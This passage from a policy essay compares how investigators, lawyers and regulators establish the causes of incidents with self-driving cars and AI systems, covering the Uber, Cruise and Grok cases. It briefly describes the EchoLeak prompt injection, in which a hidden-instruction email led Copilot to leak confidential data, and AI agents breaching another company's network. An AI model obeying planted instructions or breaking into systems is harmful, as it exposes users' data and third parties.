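In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae, a safety researcher at the University of Nottingham, later reanalysed the public reports on the crash. To draw lessons about AI systems in general, he compared the failures described in the reports and sorted them into recurring patterns, which gave him five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Epistemic sources concern what people knew, or wrongly thought they knew, about the system.

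An analysis like this does not need a single probable cause. In it, Vasquez's distraction is part of a larger pattern that includes the software's failure to retain earlier data and the recordings that nobody watched.

Macrae had less access than the NTSB, since he could not question witnesses or ask Uber for more data, but he still produced a different account of the causes. That is probably the best evidence in this case that an investigator's purpose affects the findings, because better access can't explain the difference. However, he depended on facts that others had chosen to collect. If the NTSB had never asked how many operators Uber put in each car, he could hardly have included that decision in his analysis.

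### Perhaps the evidence makes the difference

A simpler explanation for why investigators disagree is that they have seen different evidence. If so, it would matter less who leads an inquiry, as long as everyone gets the same files.

The Tempe case partly supports this explanation too. In an interview after the crash, Vasquez said that she had been watching the screen for the self-driving system and that neither of her phones had been in use. The NTSB repeated her account in an early report, while it was still gathering information about the phones and the screen. If the inquiry had ended there, investigators might have mainly blamed the screen, because Uber had recently made the remaining operator responsible for recording unusual events on it, which meant looking away from the road. But streaming records that the police obtained suggested that the phone had distracted her, and Uber's data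 showed that she hadn't touched the screen in the 19 minutes before the crash. This new evidence shifted the immediate cause from Uber's design to Vasquez's conduct.

Access may matter even more with AI agents, because different kinds of cause leave different traces. The table lists the evidence Ezell and colleagues describe for each of their three categories of cause, and adds the parties likely to hold it.

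| Kind of cause | What might go wrong | Evidence that helps to find it | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Flawed training data or methods, poor standing instructions, faulty software around the model | Documentation, records of changes, the instructions, logs from the surrounding software | Mainly the developer |
| Contextual | An unclear task, a broken tool, false or malicious information | The user's request, what the agent read, the tool's version and errors | The developer, deployer, user and toolmaker may each have a part |
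| Cognitive | The agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, makes a bad choice or carries out a good one badly | The agent's written reasoning, its answers and actions, and the time of each | Whoever keeps the agent's logs, often the developer |

The agent's reasoning and actions, the exact settings, and a working copy of the system can help with all three kinds. Without them, an investigator may be able to describe an incident but not explain it.

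One example is EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft's Copilot office assistant that let an email containing hidden instructions make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could identify from the public record a contextual cause (the malicious email) and a system cause (the failure of Copilot's software to filter out the email or block the leak), but not the cognitive error. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or it may have recognised that they were malicious and followed them anyway. Training it to tell hidden instructions from the user's would help only in the first case.

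Most investigators can obtain only some of this evidence. Public databases rarely contain any of the logs, regulators can demand them only where a law allows it, and outsiders invited by the company see only what it agrees to show them. Even the developer may not know which permissions a user gave the agent or what else was installed on the user's computer.

An investigator's access to evidence also depends on when it starts. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers the option of having nothing stored. A regulator that opens an inquiry after three months might find the developer's documentation intact but the conversation deleted. It could then find a system cause more easily than a cognitive one, even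 if it would be more useful to know what the agent misunderstood.

Even complete logs have limits, because an agent's written reasoning doesn't always match how it actually reached its answer.

The framework also has no obvious place for some causes of the Tempe crash, such as Uber's decision to remove the second operator and Arizona's failure to review test plans. Other causes fit its three categories. Discarding Herzberg's earlier positions would be a system factor, the lack of a crosswalk would be contextual, and mistaking her for a bicycle would be an error of understanding. An investigator who applied these categories carefully could therefore explain the car's behavior much better than Uber's. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list of causes isn't complete. They designed it for AI agents, so it would need an extra category to be used for investigating a company.

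### Telling the two explanations apart

The prosecutors' purpose seems to have mattered more than their access to evidence in the decisions not to charge Uber. Polk cleared the company in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB's full analysis, and she might have decided differently if she had read about the unwatched recordings and the missing safety department. But the NTSB's report was public by the time Vasquez was indicted in 2020, and Uber still faced no charge. A poor safety culture may explain a death without amounting to a crime, so better evidence of it wouldn't necessarily change a charging decision.

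The test is flawed, however, because the Maricopa County prosecutors may have left Uber alone to avoid a conflict of interest, whatever they thought of the NTSB's findings. Polk had returned the case to them because clearing Uber removed that conflict. Reopening the question of Uber's guilt would have brought the conflict back, and they might have had to give up the case again.

Purpose and access are also hard to separate because investigators ask for the evidence they think they need. They can lack a document because it never seemed relevant to them. Polk's office reviewed what others presented to it, while the NTSB wanted to prevent similar crashes and so asked Uber about staffing, drug tests and training.

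Even people with the same evidence and the same job can emphasise different things. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice-chairman, agreed with the board's conclusions but added a statement that put more weight on pedestrians' responsibility for their own safety and criticised the federal road safety regulator for failing to lead. The board discussed that failure at length but left it out of its formal list of causes.

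On balance, the Tempe case suggests that investigators' access to evidence determined what they could establish about Vasquez, while their purpose had more influence than access on how much they asked about everyone else. This interpretation rests on one crash, and the inquiries into it were not independent. The NTSB used the police's tests and records, Uber learned from the NTSB, and Macrae worked from the published reports.

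An experiment could separate the two explanations better. Researchers would give several teams of trained investigators a closed case that few people remember. They would ask half the teams whether anyone should face charges and the other half how to prevent a repeat. Within each half, some teams would get the complete file and others only what the public knew after the first week. Each team would list the causes it found, and people who didn't know which team wrote which list would compare them.

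If the teams with the complete file reached similar conclusions whatever their purpose, access would be the better explanation. Purpose would be the better explanation if their conclusions still differed according to it. Each combination of purpose and access would need several teams, so that the researchers could measure how much investigators disagree even with identical instructions. In a second round, the teams could request more documents, which would show whether a team looking for a culprit asks about staffing at all.

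This design would suit an AI incident because researchers can give every team an exact copy of the agent's logs. But the teams would be judging strangers, and nobody would have to accuse their own manager, so the experiment would not reproduce the pressure that Peerally and colleagues describe in hospitals.

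## Does the threat of punishment keep facts from investigators?

Investigators can use evidence only if somebody has kept it and either volunteers it or the investigators know to ask for it. Even an inquiry with wide powers and a sensible purpose can fail because a company left the worst ten seconds of an incident out of its report.

Some people argue that the threat of fines, prosecutions and lawsuits silences those who know most about an incident, so a government that wants to learn from incidents should promise not to punish those who report them. Others reply that reporting is costly and embarrassing, and that hardly anyone would do it without a penalty for keeping quiet. Both may be right, because a company can face one penalty for an incident and another for hiding it.

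### A company's calculation

A simple model keeps the two penalties apart. Suppose a company has had an incident that no outsider knows about. If it reports the incident, it pays R, which includes fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. If it stays silent, there is a chance d that somebody finds out. The company then pays S for the incident and an extra C for hiding it. A company that cares only about cost will report if

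R < d(S + C)

Let R and S both be 10, C be 20 and d be 0.4. Reporting costs 10, while silence costs 0.4 × (10 + 20) = 12 on average, so the company reports.

Suppose a second regulator gains authority over the same kind of incident and can impose its own fine. R and S each double to 20, and d rises slightly to 0.45. The expected cost of silence is now 0.45 × (20 + 20) = 18, which is less than the 20 it costs to report, so the company says nothing and neither regulator hears about the incident. A safe harbour could cut R back to 10, and the company would then report again.

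These numbers are illustrative, and a real company could hardly know its own d. But in the model, a heavier fine for the incident can discourage reporting, because a company that reports is sure to pay it, while a company that stays silent pays only if somebody finds out. A heavier penalty for hiding the incident encourages reporting. In the example with two regulators, either raising C from 20 to 25 or raising d above one half would restore reporting without any safe harbour.

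Cruise did not fit either of the model's assumptions, which are that a company makes decisions like a single calculating person and that it either files a report or doesn't.

### What Cruise told each authority

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked her into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

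*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) traces who knew that a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, and when. Remote-assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still moving, and could see and hear what had happened. But based on the contractors' description, Cruise's staff in San Francisco first recorded a "minor collision". The company's crisis team didn't establish that the car had dragged her until 3:45 the next morning. By the time Cruise spoke to regulators and journalists later that day, more than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging.

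| Audience | What Cruise provided on 3 October | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging | |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | A spoken summary without the dragging; a video that failed to play the crucial part; later a full copy of the video; a written report without the dragging | A second report without it on 11 October, and a corrected one on 3 November |
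| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A meeting with connection problems, in which the DMV says Cruise did not disclose the dragging | The full video between 13 and 16 October |
| Journalists | A video that ended at the impact | |

Cruise gave NHTSA the video and, on the same day, a written report that left out the most important part, the car dragging the pedestrian. NHTSA had asked on its form for a description of events after the crash as well. A paralegal drafted the report with little oversight, but Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved a version that didn't mention the dragging.

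### The lawyers' causes and the engineers' causes

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with officials and the media, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical root cause. Both reports came out in January 2024.

Quinn Emanuel focused on who knew what and who told whom. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024).

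Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises three technical errors that Exponent found. The car lost track of where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It mistook the collision for a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable. It stopped when its wheels began to slip, still without recognising that somebody was underneath. If the wheels had not slipped, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

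Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, read the two reports together and found causes that neither had emphasised. The car had sped up by about 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone in time. It could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she re-entered the lane. He criticises Cruise for removing human safety drivers too early and for letting a car move after a collision before a person had checked the scene.

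Cruise's wider safety practices were outside the scope of both the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports. Quinn Emanuel interviewed employees and contractors but no regulators, and Exponent's published report is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. His own account relies on them, so it could have the same gaps.

The reports also show an obstacle other than fear. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had spoken to the contractors connected to the car until weeks later, and a safe harbour would not have helped with that.

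### What it cost Cruise

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists five authorities that were investigating at once: the DMV, the California Public Utilities Commission, NHTSA, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The known consequences were these:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, as Cruise itself acknowledged, the department believed that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. The utilities commission suspended its permit too.
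- Cruise offered the utilities commission a settlement in January 2024, according to a filing by Cruise (2024).
- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required a plan for better crash reports and regular updates on Cruise's operations for at least two years.
- Federal prosecutors imposed a criminal fine of $500,000 in November 2024, under an agreement that lets them revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years.

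Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators, including the chief executive, left, and the company then cut its workforce by 24%.

Both fines were for inaccurate reports, not for the crash. Koopman thinks Cruise's handling of the information, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason the company had to stop operating. In the model's terms, C was much larger than S.

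Discovery was also close to certain. City officials had watched the full video, and the DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency. A second regulator adds little to d in the worked example, but can add far more when a company has told one authority and not another.

Under the model, those figures gave Cruise reason to tell everyone at once, so the model doesn't explain its behaviour well. Koopman's explanation is that managers were preoccupied with news coverage they considered unfair, and that companies in the industry tend not to volunteer what regulators haven't asked for. If he is right, the managers mainly feared bad press, so a promise to waive fines might have changed little.

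The threat of punishment later led Cruise to disclose facts. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco says it gave Cruise credit for making witnesses available, handing over some privileged documents and sharing information the government could not otherwise have obtained. Cruise cooperated in these ways after learning that it was under investigation. While dealing with NHTSA, it also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

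As part of the deal, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Ten months earlier, the law firm Cruise hired had found no intentional deception. The admission doesn't prove the law firm wrong, because a company may admit to a charge to avoid a trial that would be worse, but Cruise did accept the prosecutors' version when it had the most to lose.

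### When lawyers run the inquiry

Cruise published its lawyers' findings, but companies that suffer a cyberattack often make sure there is nothing to publish. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports this from interviews with people who respond to such attacks.

The researchers held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Each lasted 30 to 60 minutes and followed a common set of questions. To find lawyers, they contacted all ten firms that appeared on more than two of 24 public lists of insurers' approved advisers, along with well-known specialists and people whom earlier interviewees recommended. They didn't record the interviews, because recording made people uncomfortable, but at least two of the three researchers attended and one took notes. They later sent all participants a summary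 to check.

About half of the 23 lawyers normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Many lawyers had become more cautious after court decisions involving Capital One and Rutter's, two companies that hackers had breached. These decisions left them less confident that legal privilege would keep a report out of a lawsuit.

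Lawyers particularly dislike written recommendations. If an investigator lists nine improvements, the client makes three and another attack follows, the next plaintiff has a list of the six the client ignored. Some lawyers therefore pass on the advice orally or in their own summaries. Investigators compared this to a game of telephone and complained that it left technical staff with nothing to consult later or show to the manager who controlled the budget. Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was enough.

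Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report when the client had good security and had been unlucky. The surviving reports therefore underrepresent the worst failures. Insurers, regulators and the police often couldn't get any written findings.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish how common these habits are or how many later attacks they caused. It relies heavily on firms that work with insurers, leaves out companies' in-house lawyers, and concerns hacking in general. But the victim of a break-in by an AI agent may well call the same law firms and investigators. CrowdStrike, which assisted OpenAI's lawyers after the Hugging Face breach, reported that outside lawyers had directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

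These lawyers worry about private lawsuits at least as much as about regulators, so a regulator's promise not to fine their clients would remove only part of their concern. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them. In return, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write down what they think, and the company would still have to reveal what happened.

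### What happened when Denmark protected pilots

Aviation has tried a bolder solution. Denmark's experience is especially useful because the country removed confidentiality, more or less by accident, and then restored it.

In 1997 freedom-of-information rules forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports about safety problems. Christensen (2007) writes in *Learning from Incidents* that the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. The accident investigation board also stopped giving the authority additional information.

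In 2001, Denmark's parliament unanimously passed a law that required pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report a wide range of safety problems. The law barred the aviation authority from disclosing their reports or using them to prosecute the people who wrote them. Over the next two years flight reports rose by more than 75%, and the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented at an international conference. In 2007 the authority was still receiving an average of about 3,700 reports a year.

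Dekker and Laursen write that reports increased hugely in every reporting system that became confidential, and that they fell sharply or stopped when court cases threatened to expose the people who had filed them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, warned that unwarranted prosecution of controllers creates a "don't get caught" culture, as Moxon reported in *Flight International*.

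The Danish increase doesn't show the effect of immunity alone, because the same law also made reporting compulsory and confidential. Part of the increase may also have been a recovery from an earlier drop. If reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law took effect, a 75% rise would have returned them only to seven-eighths of that level.

More reports help only if somebody acts on them. Early Danish reports revealed many cases in which aircraft might have strayed onto a runway, so the authority ran a safety campaign in late 2002. Recorded cases in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The numbers are small, and most of the problem came from one airport with a complicated layout, but the decline is encouraging.

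The Danish law is less lenient than the word "non-punitive" suggests. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), people must report within 72 hours to get immunity. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who fails to report or breaks the promise of confidentiality can be fined. An employer can still send a controller for retraining.

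Denmark reduced the punishment for people who report their mistakes, added a penalty for hiding them, and made hidden mistakes more likely to be discovered. When an air traffic controller's mistake brings two planes too close together, the pilot has to report it too, and the controller can avoid punishment only by reporting the same event. An AI law could copy this by requiring both the developer and the deployer to report the same incident.

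Denmark's choice of whom to protect would be harder to copy. Danish immunity covers individuals, while most proposals for AI would protect companies. A safe harbour for companies doesn't help an engineer who fears losing their job, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have increased that fear. Companies also have shareholders, insurers and lawyers to consider, so they may not respond to immunity as pilots did.

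### India's database without penalties

India plans to apply part of this idea to AI. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a government-appointed committee, describe a national incident database that would accept reports from companies, public bodies and individuals "without the threat of penalties". Confidentiality rules would encourage organisations to report their own failures. Regulators and other authorised bodies could run smaller databases that feed into the national one.

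The committee wants regulators to keep enforcing existing laws when an AI system breaks them, to deter repeat offences, and doesn't propose a general amnesty. It also wants companies to run complaints procedures, separate from the database, for people their systems have harmed. But it cites a central bank committee's advice to be tolerant of first or one-off failures in finance.

Schwab and colleagues found that India was the only one of the twenty jurisdictions they studied to leave out penalties on purpose. Because the database is still a proposal, nobody knows whether companies would use it.

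The model suggests a weakness in the database. Reporting would be voluntary, so C would be zero. With S at 10 and d at 0.4, a company would report only if doing so cost it less than 4. The promise of no penalties helps lower that cost, but a company may still worry that a report will draw the attention of a regulator or a customer's lawyer. The guidelines don't explain what a regulator should do if it learns of a violation from the database. Denmark settled that question in its law, which also set a fine for failing to report.

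A more critical commentary on Tech Policy Press describes the guidelines as part of a hands-off approach, with suggested graded penalties and a warning that accountability must not stifle innovation.

### The case against safe harbours

Opponents object that a safe harbour makes incidents cheaper for the companies that cause them. In the example with two regulators, a silent company expects to pay 18. With the safe harbour, it reports and pays 10. The regulators learn about the incident, but the company loses almost half of its financial incentive to prevent the next one. Raising C to 25 would avoid this, because the company would report and still pay 20.

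That is a good argument for punishing concealment before forgiving incidents. But a company can conceal only what it knows, so a very heavy penalty for concealment gives it a reason not to look for problems. The lawyers who prefer to have no written report already use a version of this strategy. Harsher penalties for concealment would therefore need to come with duties to monitor AI systems and keep records.

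Victims object for a different reason: protecting companies that report can make it harder to sue them. Suppose the pharmacy chain whose chatbot gave the wrong dose tells a regulator in confidence that no pharmacist had ever checked the old leaflets. Waiving the fine takes nothing from the child's family, but if the law also keeps the admission out of court, the parents may be unable to prove that the chain was careless. A government could protect them by leaving lawsuits out of the safe harbour, although companies that mainly fear lawsuits would then have less reason to report. The split that Schwarcz and colleagues propose seems a fair compromise. The family would get the chatbot's logs and the outdated leaflet, while the company's frank discussion of what to change would stay private.

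Safe harbours are easiest to defend for near misses, because nobody needs compensation and other companies may have a lot to learn. Denmark's safe harbour similarly excluded accidents.

A company might also try to get immunity by filing a prompt but useless report. Lawmakers could deny protection to any report that omits an important fact the company knew. Cruise filed its first report to NHTSA within a day, but that report would not have qualified.

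GovAI has recommended trials of safe harbours for AI, which seems sensible given that the best evidence comes from pilots and air traffic controllers. A trial would have to measure more than the number of reports, since companies could fill a database with trivial ones. Regulators could check a sample of reports against the companies' own logs to see whether they included the most serious moments of each incident.

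## Do several investigations waste effort or correct each other?

Cruise's silence about the dragging came to light quickly because more than one authority was investigating. The company also had to answer five sets of investigators about the same crash, and they probably wanted many of the same documents. Overlapping inquiries can catch each other's mistakes, but they can also be an expensive way to gather the same information repeatedly.

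### The case for a spare

The American political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government in a 1969 essay in *Public Administration Review*. He argued that if only one office does a job, nothing stops its errors from becoming the government's errors. He had been on a plane that made an emergency landing with rudder trouble, and the pilot told him afterwards that the danger had been smaller than it seemed because other parts of the aircraft could make up for the rudder. Landau thought government offices that do similar work provide the same kind of protection, though reformers routinely complain of waste.

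His argument depends on the parts failing separately. A second brake line protects a driver only if one leak can't drain both.

Overlap may also make regulators harder to capture, because an interest group has to win over several agencies instead of one. Freeman and Rossi (2012) mention this in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* as one reason a legislature might divide authority. They also cite Judge Richard Posner, who criticised the plan to centralise American intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and preferred diversity and competition among agencies.

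### What the overlap costs

Freeman and Rossi, who are law professors, think "redundancy" is a misleading word for most of this, because it suggests that two agencies do literally the same thing. They prefer "shared regulatory space" and describe four versions of it:

- Agencies have the same job. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce American competition law.
- Agencies have neighbouring jobs. The FDA sets safety standards for most food, and the Department of Agriculture sets them for meat and poultry.
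- Agencies with different missions have to cooperate on one task, as park managers and border officers do along the Mexican border.
- Several agencies must all consent before anything can happen, which gives each of them a veto. A power line across federal land may need many such approvals.

AI incidents mostly seem to produce the second and third versions. In the case of the hospital's triage system, the device authority would want the logs to find out whether the device was safe, and the data protection authority would want the same logs to find out whose data had leaked, so cancelling either inquiry as a duplicate would leave a question unanswered.

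Overlap can still waste effort, since two agencies may each build an enforcement system where one would do. Freeman and Rossi worry more about agencies that work at cross purposes or leave gaps between them. In 2008 Congress's auditors found inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and inefficient spending in the food safety system. A newspaper article that Freeman and Rossi quote counted 71 agreements between agencies on food safety, yet experts were still complaining of dangerous gaps. Critics of American financial regulation called it both duplicative and inadequate, because some products had several regulators while some institutions had none.

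Overlapping agencies are rarely merged, even though merging them is the obvious remedy. Congressional committees don't like to give up oversight, agencies defend their budgets, and the groups that benefit from an agency defend it. Many overlaps also built up law by law into arrangements that nobody would vote for again. Freeman and Rossi therefore recommend coordination. Agencies can consult one another, which ranges from an optional phone call to a duty to get the other's consent. They can also sign agreements or make policy jointly, as the environmental and road safety regulators did with a shared rule for cars. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says it based a recommendation covering all three methods on Freeman and Rossi's work.

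Investigators could use the same tools. They could warn each other before an interview, agree in advance who secures the logs, or write one report together. But the more closely they work together, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

### When two inquiries share a source

Suppose an inquiry misses an important cause 30% of the time. If a second inquiry is equally good and entirely independent, both miss the cause only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

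Now suppose that both start from the company's own account, and that this account omits the cause 20% of the time. When it does, neither inquiry finds the cause. When it doesn't, each inquiry still misses the cause 12.5% of the time. Each one taken alone is exactly as good as before, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance that both miss is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.2125

or about 21%.

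| Number of inquiries | Chance that all miss the cause, with separate evidence | Chance that all miss it, with one company account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% |

A second inquiry that gathers its own evidence cuts the risk that every inquiry misses the cause by 21 percentage points. If it relies on the same account as the first, it cuts that risk by less than nine points, so sharing removes more than half of the benefit. A third inquiry that reads the same account adds almost nothing, and the risk can't fall below 20% however many inquiries rely on that account. But if the third gathers its own evidence and misses the cause 30% of the time, the risk falls to about 6%.

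The figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often real company accounts leave out a cause. But the pattern fits the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI and the outsiders from METR and Redwood all worked from OpenAI's transcripts, so a gap in the transcripts could have misled both groups. Hugging Face's servers were a separate source of evidence, but that evidence couldn't show the agents' motive.

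More inquiries also mean more chances to be wrong. If each of two independent inquiries has a 10% chance of blaming something that played no part in the incident, the chance that at least one does so is 19%. Somebody then has to decide which report to believe, and few legal systems assign anyone to do so.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two American financial regulators pooled their work on a sudden market crash and still left something out. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that in the next twenty. Some shares briefly traded at a cent and others at $100,000.

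The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares. The two had a history of disputes over jurisdiction, but this time their staffs worked together. They published preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

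The regulators traced the crash to an investor who wanted to protect its shareholdings by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor left the sale to an algorithm, which sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the lessons from the regulators' report, including that heavy trading doesn't reliably mean there are enough willing buyers.

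The sale was worth more than $4 billion, but the staffs didn't treat it as the whole explanation. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled traders, and buyers were becoming scarce. When the futures price fell, traders who profit from price gaps between markets spread the fall to shares. Neither agency could easily have worked this out alone, because the trouble started in one agency's market and produced its strangest prices in the other's.

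The SEC's chairman said in ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro Kanjorski comment on flash crash report* (2010) that the staffs analysed trading data, interviewed traders and reconstructed the day. They also examined aggregate order books for selected shares and funds, according to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* An aggregate order book shows how many shares people are offering to buy or sell at each price, but not who placed the orders or whether they intended to trade.

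In April 2015 the Justice Department and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, accusing him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. According to the criminal complaint, his program ran for more than two hours on the day of the crash, and its orders at times made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders in the E-mini market. The joint report had not described this activity. Anyone who looked mainly at completed trades would have missed it, because cancelled orders never become trades. The press reported that a whistleblower had pointed the authorities to the pattern.

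Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. But he did not plead guilty to causing the crash, and people still disagree about how much he contributed. The CFTC's head of enforcement said in 2015 that Sarao was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers, which was one of the conditions behind the crash. The economist Eric Aldrich, the law professor Joseph Grundfest and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin later studied the market data and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused it. According to the complaint's timeline, he had switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

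The original explanation has critics too. CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected in 2010 that the big sale made up only about 1% of the day's E-mini volume.

The second inquiry therefore added an important fact, but it may not have corrected the first inquiry's account of the cause. Sarao might have contributed to the crash, or he might just have been breaking the law on the day it happened. The second inquiry was useful because it asked a different question. The joint staffs wanted to know how the market had failed, while the enforcement lawyers wanted to know whether someone had cheated, which led them to look at who had placed and cancelled orders. Two teams looking for a market failure in the same trading data might both have missed Sarao.

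### Seven inquiries into Grok

The SEC and the CFTC at least agreed on what they were investigating, but when several bodies act under separate laws, nobody may be responsible for answering the central technical question.

Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. It often did so, sometimes with pictures of children. The table lists seven of the official inquiries that followed and their status at the end of February.

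| Who | Start | Legal question | Position at the end of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | 12 January | Did X assess and limit illegal content, as the Online Safety Act requires? | Open, but excluding images made in the separate Grok app, which Ofcom said it could not investigate under the Act |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | Did xAI break state law? | Open; a letter of 16 January demanded that xAI stop |
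| Canada's privacy commissioner | 15 January | Did X and xAI have valid consent to use people's images? | Open |
| European Commission | 26 January | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok, as the Digital Services Act requires? | Open; X was under orders to keep its Grok documents |
| Paris prosecutors | January, by widening an inquiry from 2025 | Did X or its managers commit crimes, such as complicity in spreading images of child abuse? | Open; police had searched X's Paris office |
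| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority | 3 February | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and build in suitable safeguards? | Open |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 17 February | Did X follow the GDPR, including its rules on designing products to protect data? | Open |

By then, none of the seven had published an explanation of why Grok's safeguards had failed. The two data protection authorities had the best reason to look for one, because both were asking about the system's design. The Commission might also reach one through its question about risk assessment. A prosecutor could examine the safeguards for evidence of what managers knew, but could also bring a case about the images without learning how the model had come to make them.

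An investigator would first have to establish whether a safeguard had failed or whether xAI had chosen not to have one, because the company had offered a "spicy" mode for making sexual videos since August 2025. Musk suggested in January that clever prompts might sometimes trick Grok and said that xAI would fix such bugs at once. To check that explanation, an investigator would need Grok's instructions, its test results and the discussions before its release, all of which were at xAI.

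So the number of inquiries overstates how thoroughly anyone was checking the cause. Anybody could test what Grok produced, and journalists and campaign groups did. But all seven bodies depended on the same two closely linked companies for most of the evidence about the cause. This is the situation in the right-hand column of the arithmetic.

Separate inquiries still had some advantages over a single one. Ofcom couldn't investigate the separate app, so if it had acted alone, nobody in Britain would have investigated images made there. The Information Commissioner's Office could investigate xAI directly. Public pressure could also work before any regulator reached a finding. X limited image requests to paying users on 9 January and announced tighter limits on 14 January, before most of these inquiries had begun. If the British, Irish and Canadian privacy authorities had shared a technical team,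 they could have asked xAI for the evidence once and then applied their own laws to it.

### Counting the reports

A company may have to report an incident to each of these bodies before any of them investigates. In September 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security reported that 22 federal agencies had 45 separate requirements to report cyber incidents, with seven more proposed. The requirements used different definitions, deadlines and forms. The department recommended a common definition and timeline, and a form that agencies could share.

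That count of rules doesn't show how many a typical company must follow, since a power company, for example, doesn't answer to the banking regulators. The rules are also for cyber incidents in general, and many AI failures wouldn't qualify. But when a company's agent has just broken into somebody else's network, its engineers probably have more useful work to do than entering the same facts on four forms.

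To address this, the European Commission proposed a single entry point in November 2025. Companies would send one notification to a portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the portal would forward it to the right authorities. According to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting*, the portal would initially cover five laws: NIS2, the GDPR, DORA for financial firms, and the laws on critical infrastructure and digital identity. It would start at least 18 months after the law passed.

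Companies' underlying duties would hardly change. The GDPR's deadline would move from 72 to 96 hours, but the other deadlines would stay the same, so a company might still have to send a short warning on the first day and more details later. Slaughter and May doubt that "report once" would be true in practice.

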